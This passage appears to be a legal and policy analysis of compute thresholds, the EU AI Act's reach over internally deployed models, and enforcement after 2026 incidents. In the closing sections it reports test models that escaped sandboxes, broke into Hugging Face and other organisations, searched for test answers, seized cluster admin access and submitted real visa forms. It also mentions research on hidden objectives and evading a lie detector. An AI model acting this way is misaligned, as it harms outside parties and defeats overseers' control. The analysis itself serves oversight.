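Finally, a developer can shift computing from training to the time when somebody uses the model. Apertus 1.5 has an optional "thinking" mode in which it reasons before answering. Xu and colleagues found that turning it on raised the 8-billion-parameter version's mathematics results by up to 20 points, with the same weights and training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability which would otherwise need 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 if the model could try a problem many times, reason for longer or combine several answers. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but more computing at the time of use can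 make up for less training. None of the compute-threshold rules that *Beyond Training* compares attaches a duty to computing at the time of use.

The extra computing costs money each time it is used, so this approach is expensive for a product with millions of users. It makes more sense for a few very valuable problems. A company that uses its own model to design the next one, as in Case C, has that kind of problem and plenty of chips.

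### Is there a real Case D?

A start-up could easily fall into Case D, with a model trained using more than 10^26 operations but too little revenue to trigger the heavier duties, because investors can pay for the chips long before the company earns much from customers.

The revenue test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that earned $400 million in 2027 and $5 billion in 2028 would not become a large frontier developer until January 2029, however powerful its models were before then.

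It is harder to name a company that fits Case D. xAI clearly met the compute test with Grok-3, but the revenue test includes affiliates, so the revenue of any other company Elon Musk controls would count towards its total. Chinese developers are the other obvious candidates. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* notes that the six leading ones together earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. But the Chinese models on Epoch AI's 2025 list all fell below 10^26, and some of their makers, such as ByteDance, have large revenues from other businesses. Case D is therefore a gap in the law that no company has been publicly shown to use, although outsiders are least likely to know the compute and revenue of secretive start-ups.

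### Why legislators still use compute

A developer can estimate how much compute a training run will use before it starts, and anyone far below the threshold can ignore the law. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls this a key advantage of the threshold because it avoids slowing down low-risk training. The paper adds that governments used to learn about a new model only when its developer announced it or chose to tell them earlier.

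Defenders of the threshold can also accept most of the counterexamples above, because they want it only as a first filter, and a filter can miss some models and still be useful. This defence is stronger for the EU, which can add models that the filter misses, than for the American states, where a developer that has never trained a model with more than 10^26 operations has no duties under these laws.

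Compute is also fairly easy to check, though not exactly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that regulators in the three jurisdictions it compares rely on developers' own figures. An inspector who knew the number of chips and the running time could calculate the compute independently, but would have to guess how efficiently the chips worked. Meta reported reaching 38–43% of peak speed when it trained Llama 3.1, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026). The Apertus figures imply about 32%. Such an estimate easily distinguishes Apertus from a model above 10^26, but it can't settle whether a model close to that threshold is above it.

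### Up or down?

There is broad agreement that the thresholds need regular revision, but there are good reasons both to raise and to lower them. Cheaper computing is a reason to raise them, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* expects the 10^26 level to rise over time so that it affects only a small number of frontier systems. But the thresholds may also need to fall as methods improve, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) stresses that such progress would soon make any fixed threshold outdated.

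Raising the threshold to protect universities will therefore exempt more of the efficient commercial models, while lowering it to cover those models will also cover Apertus. Which mistake is worse depends mainly on how dangerous one thinks a model like DeepSeek-V3 is. If only frontier models are dangerous, raising the threshold adds little risk. If models become dangerous at a fixed level of ability, more developers will reach that level every year, including some universities.

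The EU has the most flexible arrangement. Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the 10^25 threshold, though *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the article contains no formula for doing so. The European Commission (2025) had outside experts write six reports on how to classify models, including one on training compute, but *Beyond Training* still listed the threshold at 10^25 in September 2026.

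The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the largest models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein model trained with 10^24 operations, less than a sixth of the computing used for Apertus. Designation addresses the complaint that small models can be dangerous, but it also means that staying below the threshold does not fully protect a university in the EU. Six months after designation, the provider can ask for a reassessment, but it must give new and detailed reasons, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*.

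California's process is slower because its yearly review can only recommend changes to the legislature. New York and Illinois wrote the same thresholds into their own acts, so a change in California would not apply there. Unless they made the same change, a developer could be covered in one state and exempt in another.

### Tests, budgets and whole companies

A law could instead depend on what a model can do, such as its score on a hacking or biology test. This would cover DeepSeek-V3 and a distilled model if they were dangerous enough, and leave out a large but harmless one. But a developer learns the score only after training, so the test can't determine who needs good security during training. Universities might also have to test every model to find out whether the law covered them, which a compute threshold would spare them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* argues that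 tests would miss unknown risks and so can't be the main trigger, but proposes using them to decide where to set the compute threshold, which seems a better use for them.

Spending on AI research is a more promising trigger for Case D, because a start-up must pay for chips whether or not it has customers. This spending also changes less when a company switches methods. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, even though the final training run for GPT-5 was probably smaller than the one for GPT-4.5. Most universities would be far below any limit meant for such companies.

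A spending threshold would depend on how companies keep their accounts. The $5 billion figure consists of $3 billion for training and $2 billion that Epoch AI estimated by assuming that OpenAI spreads the cost of its research chips over two years. If OpenAI spreads it over four years, the same accounts imply $7 billion. A company near a legal limit could choose whichever method kept it below the limit. Timing also complicates the measurement, because companies pay for most of the research months before a release. When Epoch AI compared research spending with training costs at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, it had to match each period's spending with models released a quarter later.

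Ball and Ramakrishnan go further and propose regulating companies instead of models. A covered company would have duties for everything it did with AI, whether a particular model took 9 × 10^25 or 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train. This suits Case C especially well, since the risk there comes from how the company uses its models in-house and how well it guards them. It also suits research, which rarely involves only one model. A team may test an idea on 50 small models before anyone trains a large one.

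The weakness of this approach is that it can miss a small developer with a dangerous model. Someone who fine-tunes or distils a frontier model may spend very little and never come under a law about big companies. A rule based on spending could also cover a carmaker or bank with a large AI budget and no frontier model, unless it kept some test of what the company builds. A frontier company could also move sensitive work to a university or a new firm with a small budget, so the law would need rules about affiliates and joint projects at least as good as SB 53's.

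SB 53 already regulates companies to some extent, because its heavier duties depend on revenue as well as compute. The legislature could close the gap in Case D by accepting high research spending in place of high revenue, while keeping the compute test for everyone. The rich start-up would then have the heavier duties, and a consortium like the one behind Apertus would stay outside the law until it trained a model more than ten times as large.

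## Whether the EU exemptions cover models used only inside a company

The company in Case C, which uses an unreleased model to build the next one, far exceeds every size threshold. In the EU, it can avoid the duties for the most capable models only if the AI Act does not cover in-house use or a research exemption applies. SB 53 requires large companies to manage the risks of internal use, but the AI Act does not mention internal deployment by name.

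Companies often use a model internally before releasing it. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before its release, and reports a common view among AI researchers that the most capable models at any given time are often internal. Some may never be released. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, quotes OpenAI's finding that when OpenAI models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role.

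Much of this in-house work is AI research. Google DeepMind's coding agent, AlphaEvolve, is built on its Gemini models and has made training those models more efficient. In 2025, OpenAI said it could have an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated researcher by March 2028. By September 2026, Andrš could cite several statements from AI companies that AI was heavily involved in their research and development. The worry is that models that design their successors could improve faster than people can understand or control them.

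Pistillo wrote the memorandum on this question for Apollo Research. It came out in December 2025 and was revised in January 2026. Pistillo finds four grounds on which in-house use might bring a company under the Act, considers three objections, and concludes that the question is still open.

### Four grounds for applying the Act

The most straightforward argument that the Act covers internal use is that the company has put a system into service. Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". The Act does not define "supply", but Pistillo infers from other EU product laws that it means making something available, which a company can do for its own staff. The Act's definition of an AI system also doesn't distinguish between customers and employees. If an American company lets engineers in its Dublin office use a coding agent built on an unreleased model, it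 has probably put that agent into service in the EU.

It is harder to argue that the company has placed the system on the market, which requires supply "in the course of a commercial activity". In the Blue Guide, this means a business-related context, and a 2023 EU regulation with the same phrase includes use in a trader's own business. On that basis, a company could place a system on the market without giving anyone outside access to it. Pistillo doubts this reading because it strains the ordinary meaning of the words and leaves little difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service.

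Pistillo also cites the European Commission's guidelines, which give a model "used for internal processes" as an example of placing a model on the market. The full example requires that the processes be essential for providing a product or service to others, or that they affect the rights of people in the EU. The guidelines therefore support a much narrower claim than the memorandum makes.

The Act also applies to deployers in the EU, and a deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The definition does not exclude a company that uses its own system, so a European developer would clearly qualify. Pistillo would also count the European staff of a foreign developer as deployers. That is less certain, because an engineer normally uses a work tool under the employer's authority, and the employer may be in California.

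The last ground covers providers and deployers outside the EU when people in the EU use their system's output. In Pistillo's example, a company based outside the EU runs a research agent there and shares the results with staff in the EU, who use them in their work. The Act might then apply even though nobody in the EU has used the agent itself.

These grounds would have little effect by themselves, because they mostly concern systems, and the Act's requirements for a system depend on its purpose. AI research is not on the list of high-risk uses, so a company would have few duties for an agent that writes training code. It would have many for a tool that ranks its employees for promotion.

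The relevant duties in Case C are the extra ones for general-purpose models with systemic risk, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. If the company had signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, it would also have to test the model's ability to automate AI research. The European Commission points out that the rules for general-purpose models apply only to providers, and a company becomes a provider by placing the model on the market.

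The memorandum's first objection concerns Article 2(1)(a), which covers systems that a company places on the market or puts into service, but covers general-purpose models only when they are placed on the market. A company could therefore admit that it has put its in-house agent into service and still deny that it has any duties for the model inside it.

### How a model can reach the market without leaving the company

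Pistillo's main answer combines a fact about how companies use models with a sentence from Recital 97:

1. The models that frontier companies use in-house are usually general-purpose models. There are exceptions, such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the structure of proteins.
2. A model can do little by itself. To run experiments, it needs software tools, access to the company's code and chips, and permission to use them. With these additions, it becomes part of an AI system.
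3. When the company's staff start using that system, the company puts it into service.
4. Under Recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service has also placed the model on the market.
5. The company therefore has the duties of a model provider, even if nobody outside has used the model.

The law firm Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* calls the rule in step 4 a "rather hidden but significant legal fiction", meaning the law treats something as having happened whether or not it did. The rule would apply unless the company used the model without building it into a system, which is rare in practice.

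Pistillo adds that the opposite result would make little sense, because if the Act excluded in-house general-purpose models and the systems built on them, it would regulate tools based on weak, narrow models but not the most capable ones. This argument is weaker than it looks, because excluding the model would not necessarily exclude the system. The in-house agent would still have to meet any requirements for systems and would escape only the duties specific to models, although those are the duties that matter in Case C.

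The main difficulty for this argument is the next sentence of Recital 97, under which the duties for models should "in any case not apply" when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The words "in any case" suggest that this exception overrides the rule in step 4. Pistillo quotes the sentence in a footnote but doesn't address it in the main argument.

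Weil's *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?* (2025), a law firm's guide for businesses, relies on that exception. It answers "Generally, no" to the question of whether the Act applies to a general-purpose model that a company uses only internally. In its first example, a financial technology company has a model that makes investment recommendations only its staff can see. The Act applies because the model is essential to the service and influences what happens to clients. In the second example, the Act does not apply to another company's model, which helps employees draft internal reports.

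Case C falls between these examples. The company sells access to its models, so it could hardly stay in business without building new ones, and it may depend on the in-house model to do so. But the exception refers to "providing" a product, not developing one, and current customers would notice nothing if the company switched off the in-house model. The second argument fits the wording better, so on Weil's reading the company probably has no duties as long as the model only writes code and runs experiments. If the model also sorts Europeans' conversations with a chatbot into training data for its successor, it may affect their privacy rights, in which case the exception would not apply.

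### Models with systemic risk

Weil does not mention the next sentence of *Recital 97*, under which general-purpose models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations" because of their possible harm. It makes no exception for in-house use. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, so this sentence concerns nearly every model that a frontier company would use to build the next one.

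The European Commission once interpreted the exception for internal processes as excluding models with systemic risk. Its set of answers from early 2025, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, lists the absence of such risk as the exception's third condition. Under that interpretation, a company's report-writing model could stay outside the rules, but a frontier model could not.

The Commission's later statements do not include the recital's condition about systemic risk. The guidelines of July 2025 list only internal processes that are essential to a product or service or that affect people's rights. In answers available in April 2026, the Commission describes internal use as placing a model on the market "at least if" one of those conditions holds. The phrase "at least if" allows for other cases, and the sentence about systemic risk is still in the recital, although a frontier company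 could argue that the Commission has changed its position.

A company might also argue that the "relevant" obligations are only those that already apply to a model on the market, so the sentence cannot determine when a model counts as being on the market. That reading is possible, but the sentence directly follows the exception for in-house use, and "always" would add little if it did not limit that exception.

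The table compares the three readings for models that a company has built into a system and put into service in the EU.

| In-house use | Pistillo's main argument | Weil | Commission, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary general-purpose model helps staff write internal reports | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| An ordinary general-purpose model helps a bank's staff advise clients | Covered | Covered | Covered |
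| A frontier model helps build the next one | Covered | Probably not, unless the work is essential to a product or affects people's rights | Covered |

The Commission's early reading seems the best of the three because it gives effect to all three sentences of the recital. Its result is also sensible, since an ordinary business that builds a model for office work poses little of the danger that the systemic-risk rules address.

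All three readings are vulnerable because they rely on a recital, which cannot override the Act's articles. The articles define placing on the market as a supply "for distribution or use on the Union market", so a company could argue that giving a tool to its own engineers does not supply anything to a market. A court might answer that the articles leave "supply" undefined and that the recital explains how it applies here. The European Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but it accepts that they bind nobody and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

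Andrš argues that the Act may apply to models that companies never release. This claim is more cautious than Pistillo's, and it is correct on any of the three readings, since even Weil would apply the Act to some models that never leave the company.

### Work on the model and work by the model

In Case C, the pre-market exemption in Article 2(8) covers the company's work on the successor model, which is still in development. The current model is already in use as a tool, so the exemption may not cover it, even though the company is doing research and has released nothing. Pistillo argues that Article 2(8) covers only the time before a system is first deployed, whether inside or outside the company, and therefore supports applying the Act to internal deployment.

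The company could reply that it is still testing the current model. This is plausible if 50 engineers try a coding agent for a week and record its mistakes, but much less plausible if the whole research department has relied on the agent for a year and nobody is collecting results. An inspector could check whether the trial had a plan and an end date, and whether the agent's code went into real projects.

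Article 3(63) gives the company a better argument, because its exception for models used in research before release does not require the research to be about the model itself. On this reading, a company could use a model of any size to automate its research for years without the model counting as a general-purpose model, as long as the company did not place it on the market.

The usual reply is that the exception ends once the company places the model on the market, which includes building it into an in-house system. But then using the model for research both qualifies for the exception and ends it. The two rules fit together better if the exception covers only work on the model, such as testing it or training it further. Using a finished model to write its successor's code would then count as ordinary use.

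That reading also suits the law's purpose, because otherwise an exception meant for prototypes would cover one of the most consequential things a company can do with a model. But the article's wording does not require that reading, and a court that read it literally could decide for the company. The company would have a weaker case if it also used the model for tasks such as marketing or recruitment, because Recital 97 limits the exception to models used solely for research and development. In September 2026, the law firm Slaughter and May (2026) still described many of the issues most important to providers as unclear.

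### Whether automated AI research is science

The scientific research exemption would most help a company that uses its models only internally, because it still applies after a system goes into use. Pistillo considers it the main exception for internal deployment, but a narrow one.

Interpretability research, which studies how models compute their answers, has one of the strongest claims to be scientific. Pistillo describes this work as often not immediately useful for products and possible to do on small models in controlled conditions, which fits the test borrowed from the EU's chemicals law. The same goes for models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw. Some researchers have given a model a hidden objective to study whether auditors could find it. Others have trained a model to recognise when it is being tested, so they could try out a method for changing this behaviour.

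Work on the next commercial model probably fails the test because its purpose is to improve a product. Publishing what an agent discovers along the way would not change that purpose.

Many projects are harder to classify. In one experiment that Pistillo counts as science, researchers used a lie detector while training a model to find out whether the model would become more honest or just learn to fool the detector. That is a good scientific question, but a company would also want to use the method in its products if it made the model more honest. The experiment should probably stay exempt if the researchers trained the model only to answer the question. A company that was already planning to add the detector to its next product would have a weaker case for exemption.

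The company also has to distinguish the model being studied from any model used to study it. If an interpretability team trains a small model and examines it, the small model should be exempt. If the team uses the company's general research agent to examine the small model, that does not make the agent exempt, because the company built the agent for many purposes and other teams use it on products.

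The team could build a separate interpretability agent on top of the company's frontier model. On Pistillo's reading of Article 2(6), the agent might be exempt, while the obligations for the frontier model inside it would still apply. To exempt the model as well, the company would have to train it only for science and never use it for anything else, which would be expensive.

The exemption also covers a model's output, so a very rich company might still try to rely on it by training a large model as an automated scientist, using it only to study how models learn, and letting its product teams use the results. An investigator would have to show that the research was product-oriented from the start, for example because the product teams chose the questions or saw the answers first.

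### Use outside the EU

The analysis so far assumes that somebody uses the system in the EU. A company could instead keep its research model in the United States and block European staff from using it. It would then not be using the system "in the Union" and would have no deployer there. Pistillo acknowledges that it is unclear how courts will interpret "in the Union" and "on the Union market".

The rule on output might still apply if the company sent the model's research results to its European offices. But that rule covers AI systems, not general-purpose models, so it wouldn't clearly impose the duties that matter in Case C. The company could also avoid the rule by no longer sending the results.

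The successor is probably not itself an output of the in-house model, even though Europeans use it once the company releases it. Recital 12 describes outputs as including predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. Computer code could count as content, but a whole new model does not fit that description well, especially when people and other software also helped to build it. Treating the successor as an output would also make the Act too broad, because a foreign carmaker that used AI to design an engine would come under it whenever it sold the car in Europe.

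A more promising argument rests on the European Commission's published answers, which count internal use as placing a model on the market if it is essential for serving "third parties on the Union market". This condition depends on where the customers are, so it can cover a model that runs outside the EU. If a company uses an unreleased model in California to check its European chatbot for misuse, and could not safely offer the chatbot without it, the Commission could treat the checking model as placed on the EU market. It would have more difficulty with the model in Case C, which helps to build a future product but plays no part in the current service.

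The guidelines also deal with a model that one company supplies to another outside the EU. If the second company builds the model into a system and sells that system in Europe, the European Commission treats the model as placed on the EU market. The original developer can avoid becoming the model's provider by clearly excluding use in Europe. Case C involves only one company, but the rule suggests that a developer can keep a model outside the Act by deliberately keeping it out of Europe.

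If a company sells one version of a model in the EU and keeps a stronger version from the same pre-training run for its own researchers, the European Commission counts both as one model, which is already on the market. The systemic-risk duties last for that model's whole life, so they should cover the in-house version too. The company needs a new pre-training run to have a separate model that it has never placed on the market.

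The outcome in Case C therefore depends on where the company uses the model and where the model came from.

| Version of Case C | Likely position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Engineers in the EU use a research agent built on an unreleased frontier model | Probably covered, including the duties for systemic risk |
| Only engineers outside the EU use it, and the results stay there too | Probably not covered |
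| The in-house model is a stronger version of one already on sale in the EU | Probably covered as part of that model |
| The company trains a separate model solely to study how models work | Exempt as scientific research |

Even if the Act does not cover an in-house model in California, the Commission may learn about it when the company releases another model in Europe. Companies that have signed the Code of Practice must give the Commission a report on each model with systemic risk. As Pistillo notes, the report must describe in general terms how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI models. This could reveal that the company is using an unreleased model for much of the development work. But the reporting requirement would not oblige the company to assess the unreleased model's risks, and a company that has not signed the code can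 show compliance in other ways.

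## 2026: test models that broke into outside systems, and the first EU enforcement

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing in-house had broken into other organisations' systems. Google disclosed a similar case in September. In each case, a model had left the company's test environment. The European Commission now has to decide whether the AI Act applies to such tests. The Act's pre-market exemption covers testing before release, but the affected organisations had never agreed to take part.

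### What the companies disclosed

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills internally, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and the models had searched for the answers to the test.

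The two models that matter most for the law are GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and a more capable one that OpenAI at first called a "pre-release model". A week later OpenAI described the second model as an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release, and announced that it had deactivated the prototype. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, attributes most of the break-in to agents running on the prototype, which obtained a limited amount of private data. Agents running on Sol copied some private test data into a public dataset.

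The August account also says that OpenAI staff saw test models using the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp its significance. OpenAI then restarted the evaluations, and the break-in at Hugging Face followed within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several such signs or failed to act on them.

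Anthropic's model gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In October, Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions during tests. In one case, a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the real website (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The State Department processed none of them. On 18 September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a security test, apparently misidentifying them as part of the exercise (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

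The public record is probably incomplete. Outside researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki and written about 18,000 posts there over two months. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September, but its leadership had known for weeks, according to Reuters reporting cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. In July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* warned that silence from Google and other developers did not mean they had nothing to disclose. Google's announcement two months later supports this.

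### From information requests to possible investigations

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August. It can demand documents, evaluate models and ask a provider to restrict or withdraw one from the EU market. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The unit using these powers had 36 people, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* reports that the office had planned to rely mainly on informal talks with companies and to use its formal powers where talks fell short.

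By late September the Commission had sent its first formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the Act's scientific panel on 9 October that the requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The Commission asked about security, outside evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether companies run models in environments the models can't break out of.

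On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how they had changed their safety practices since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, Uuk writes.

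Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, and that these could open that month or in January. No investigation had opened by 6 December. That day, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

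The duties for new general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission's power to fine providers did not apply until 2 August 2026, three weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI could therefore argue that a fine for its conduct in July would be retroactive. The Commission would have a stronger case against failures that continued after 2 August, such as an inadequate risk assessment left uncorrected. It can also fine a company for giving incomplete answers to its questions, whatever a court later decides about the break-in.

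### The whole-life argument

Anselm Küsters, a digital policy expert at the think tank cep, thinks the Hugging Face break-in probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that Article 2(8) exempts testing before release, and that the duty to report serious incidents falls on providers whose models are on the market. Companies could also cite the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which leaves out models used for research before release.

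The Commission disagrees. It told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Several parts of the Act support this:

- Under Article 52, the duty to notify the Commission about the largest models can arise during training.
- Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its release and use.
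- Recital 114 expects providers to evaluate a model before they first release it, and to manage its risks throughout its life.
- Recital 115 expects them to report a serious incident that a model's "development or use" causes.

If every duty began on the day of release, much of this would have no purpose.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 go further than the Act's articles. They treat a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run and including the provider's later training. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, similarly commits companies in its safety chapter to managing systemic risk during development as well as after release. They must run lighter checks along the way and do a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market.

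However, neither the non-binding guidelines nor the voluntary Code can narrow Article 2(8). The Commission therefore has to show that the Act itself makes an exception to that article for the largest models.

Its best argument is that a specific rule normally prevails over a general one. Article 2(8) applies to all AI, while Articles 52 and 55 apply to a handful of models and contain duties that a company can carry out only before release. A company could answer that these duties are conditions for entering the market, so training a model carelessly breaks the law only if the company then releases it. For most commercial models the two readings eventually give the same result, but under the second the Commission would have to wait until release.

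Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that specialists have not agreed on how the AI Office can use its powers when a company has not finished testing a model. Gori describes the Act as product legislation built around release and first use, which fits badly with an unreleased model that has already interacted with real systems.

Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, believes that the Commission has the legal powers it needs and that the AI Office mainly lacks political backing, money and technical expertise. But the last power he lists, restricting or recalling dangerous models, applies to models "placed on the EU market", so it does not solve the problem Gori raised.

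The Commission's officials have also sometimes been more cautious. In May, before Anthropic had released its Mythos model to the general public, the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told members of the European Parliament that Anthropic would come under the office's jurisdiction to operate in the EU. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, she hoped that Anthropic would have taken all the Code's precautions "if and when" it released Mythos. In these remarks, she did not say that the duties had applied since training began.

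### A research model that never had a release date

The whole-life argument is weakest for the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because a duty to prepare a model properly for the market makes sense only if the model is meant to be released. OpenAI says this one was never meant for release.

| Model in the test | Do the duties for systemic risk apply? |
|---|---|
| A model already on the EU market | Yes, including during later in-house tests |
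| A model in training for release in the EU | Probably, though perhaps the Commission can enforce them only after release |
| An unreleased version from the same pre-training run as a model on the EU market | Yes, if a court accepts the guidelines |
| A separate research model that the company uses only in tests | Probably not |

The Commission would therefore need to know which pre-training run produced the research model. OpenAI describes the model as comparable in scale to Sol, and began a later stage of training on several research models in May and June. If one of OpenAI's commercial models came from the same pre-training run, the guidelines would treat the two as one model, which was already on the market. If OpenAI pre-trained the research model separately, the Commission would have to rely on its in-house use, and that argument is weaker for a model that a company only tests than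 for one its staff use in their daily work.

A company's intentions can also change, or it can misdescribe them. OpenAI first referred to a "pre-release model" and within a week said it was "never intended for public release". The two descriptions may be consistent, since "pre-release" can mean only that a model is unreleased. But if intention decides whether the duties apply, a company has a reason to call every large model a research prototype until shortly before launch. An investigator could compare the label with product plans, budgets and what happened to earlier prototypes.

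The Commission may not have to win this argument, because OpenAI also has duties for the models it sells. Article 55 requires providers to protect models with systemic risk and their physical infrastructure. OpenAI says the agents also compromised parts of its internal research infrastructure and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. If that put the weights of a commercial model at risk, the Commission could investigate whether OpenAI had secured that model adequately, even if the attacker was a research prototype. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or on how its products worked, but that doesn't establish whether the weights were at risk.

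Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could also count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The obvious evidence would be the warnings OpenAI missed in May and July. The Commission would still have to connect the failure to a model covered by the Act. Sol took part in the same evaluations, and the connection might not be difficult to show if the same staff and test environment served both research and commercial models.

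Even if the Commission succeeds, its strongest remedy, withdrawing the model, would do little here because nobody sells the model and OpenAI has already deactivated it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, made a similar point to Soares, observing that a provider can claim to have shut one model down and moved to another. He would rather check whether companies keep the promises they made in the Code, such as reassessing risks after a serious incident. Regulators could also spell out what they may demand, including restrictions on internet access until a company has fixed the problem.

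### When a test reaches a real system

Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but a test that reaches an outside server by accident doesn't fit the Act's definition of such testing well. The definition describes a trial that a developer runs outside the laboratory to gather data. OpenAI planned a closed test and wanted no data from Hugging Face, so it is doubtful that the test would lose its exemption on this ground.

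A regulator could reply that the exception exists to protect people outside the laboratory, who face the same danger whether or not the company planned to involve them. This argument fits the rule's purpose better than its wording. It is stronger if a company knows its tests have reached the outside world and continues them. Some OpenAI staff knew in late May that test models had reached the internet, but the Act doesn't specify whose knowledge counts or how much is enough.

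Anthropic's visa-form case is harder for the company to defend, because the model was practising the same task it then performed on the government's website, and it evidently had access to the live web. Anthropic could still point out that it had supplied a practice form and intended the model to use only that.

Article 2(8) also requires exempt research to follow other EU law, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act shows. Breaking into a computer system may well breach that law. But the requirement does not state that a breach ends the exemption, and it could just be a reminder that other laws still apply. If every breach ended the exemption, a minor privacy mistake would bring a whole research project under the Act.

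Even if the Commission established that the evaluation was real-world testing, it might gain very little. The evaluation would lose the exemption and fall under the Act, but hacking evaluations are not among the high-risk uses. The relevant duties are those for general-purpose models with systemic risk, and to apply them the Commission would still have to show that the model is, or will be, on the market. The Council of Europe's convention has a criterion better suited to accidents, because it depends on how testing could affect people's rights.

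### Which incidents the EU hears about

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" serious incidents (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

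Whether OpenAI had to report the incident may have depended on which models happened to be in its test. OpenAI stated on 28 July that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face, which implies that Sol was already out. Sol had copied private data, and if it was on the EU market, the duty to report incidents involving it clearly applied. If the research model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that it had no duty to report. The next company to have such an accident may be testing only unreleased models, and the Commission's right to a report would then depend on the disputed whole-life argument.

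The Act's definition of a serious incident creates a second gap. It covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The theft of test answers does not clearly fit any of these categories. The Code of Practice partly fills this gap by setting a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. But in the wiki case nobody has shown that OpenAI's agents stole anything or caused measurable harm, and The Next Web could find no deadline that clearly applied. OpenAI filed a report anyway, and the Commission confirmed receiving it but would not say when.

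Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about an incident in May. OpenAI's models had left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. If the Commission considers that report mandatory, it already applies the reporting duty to at least some testing accidents. No court has yet reviewed that position.

Küsters compares AI unfavourably with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as ordinary ones. He wants the Commission to clarify, through the Code or new guidance, how companies should report serious incidents in tests before release. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* adds that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation even when a company reports an incident. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined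 the Hugging Face case, but OpenAI chose to allow this. They had agreed not to examine whether the company acted properly on what it knew, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

### The same events under California's SB 53

SB 53 does not depend on release in the way the EU Act does, yet California did not require a report either. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's emergency office, concluded that the hack "did not meet the threshold".

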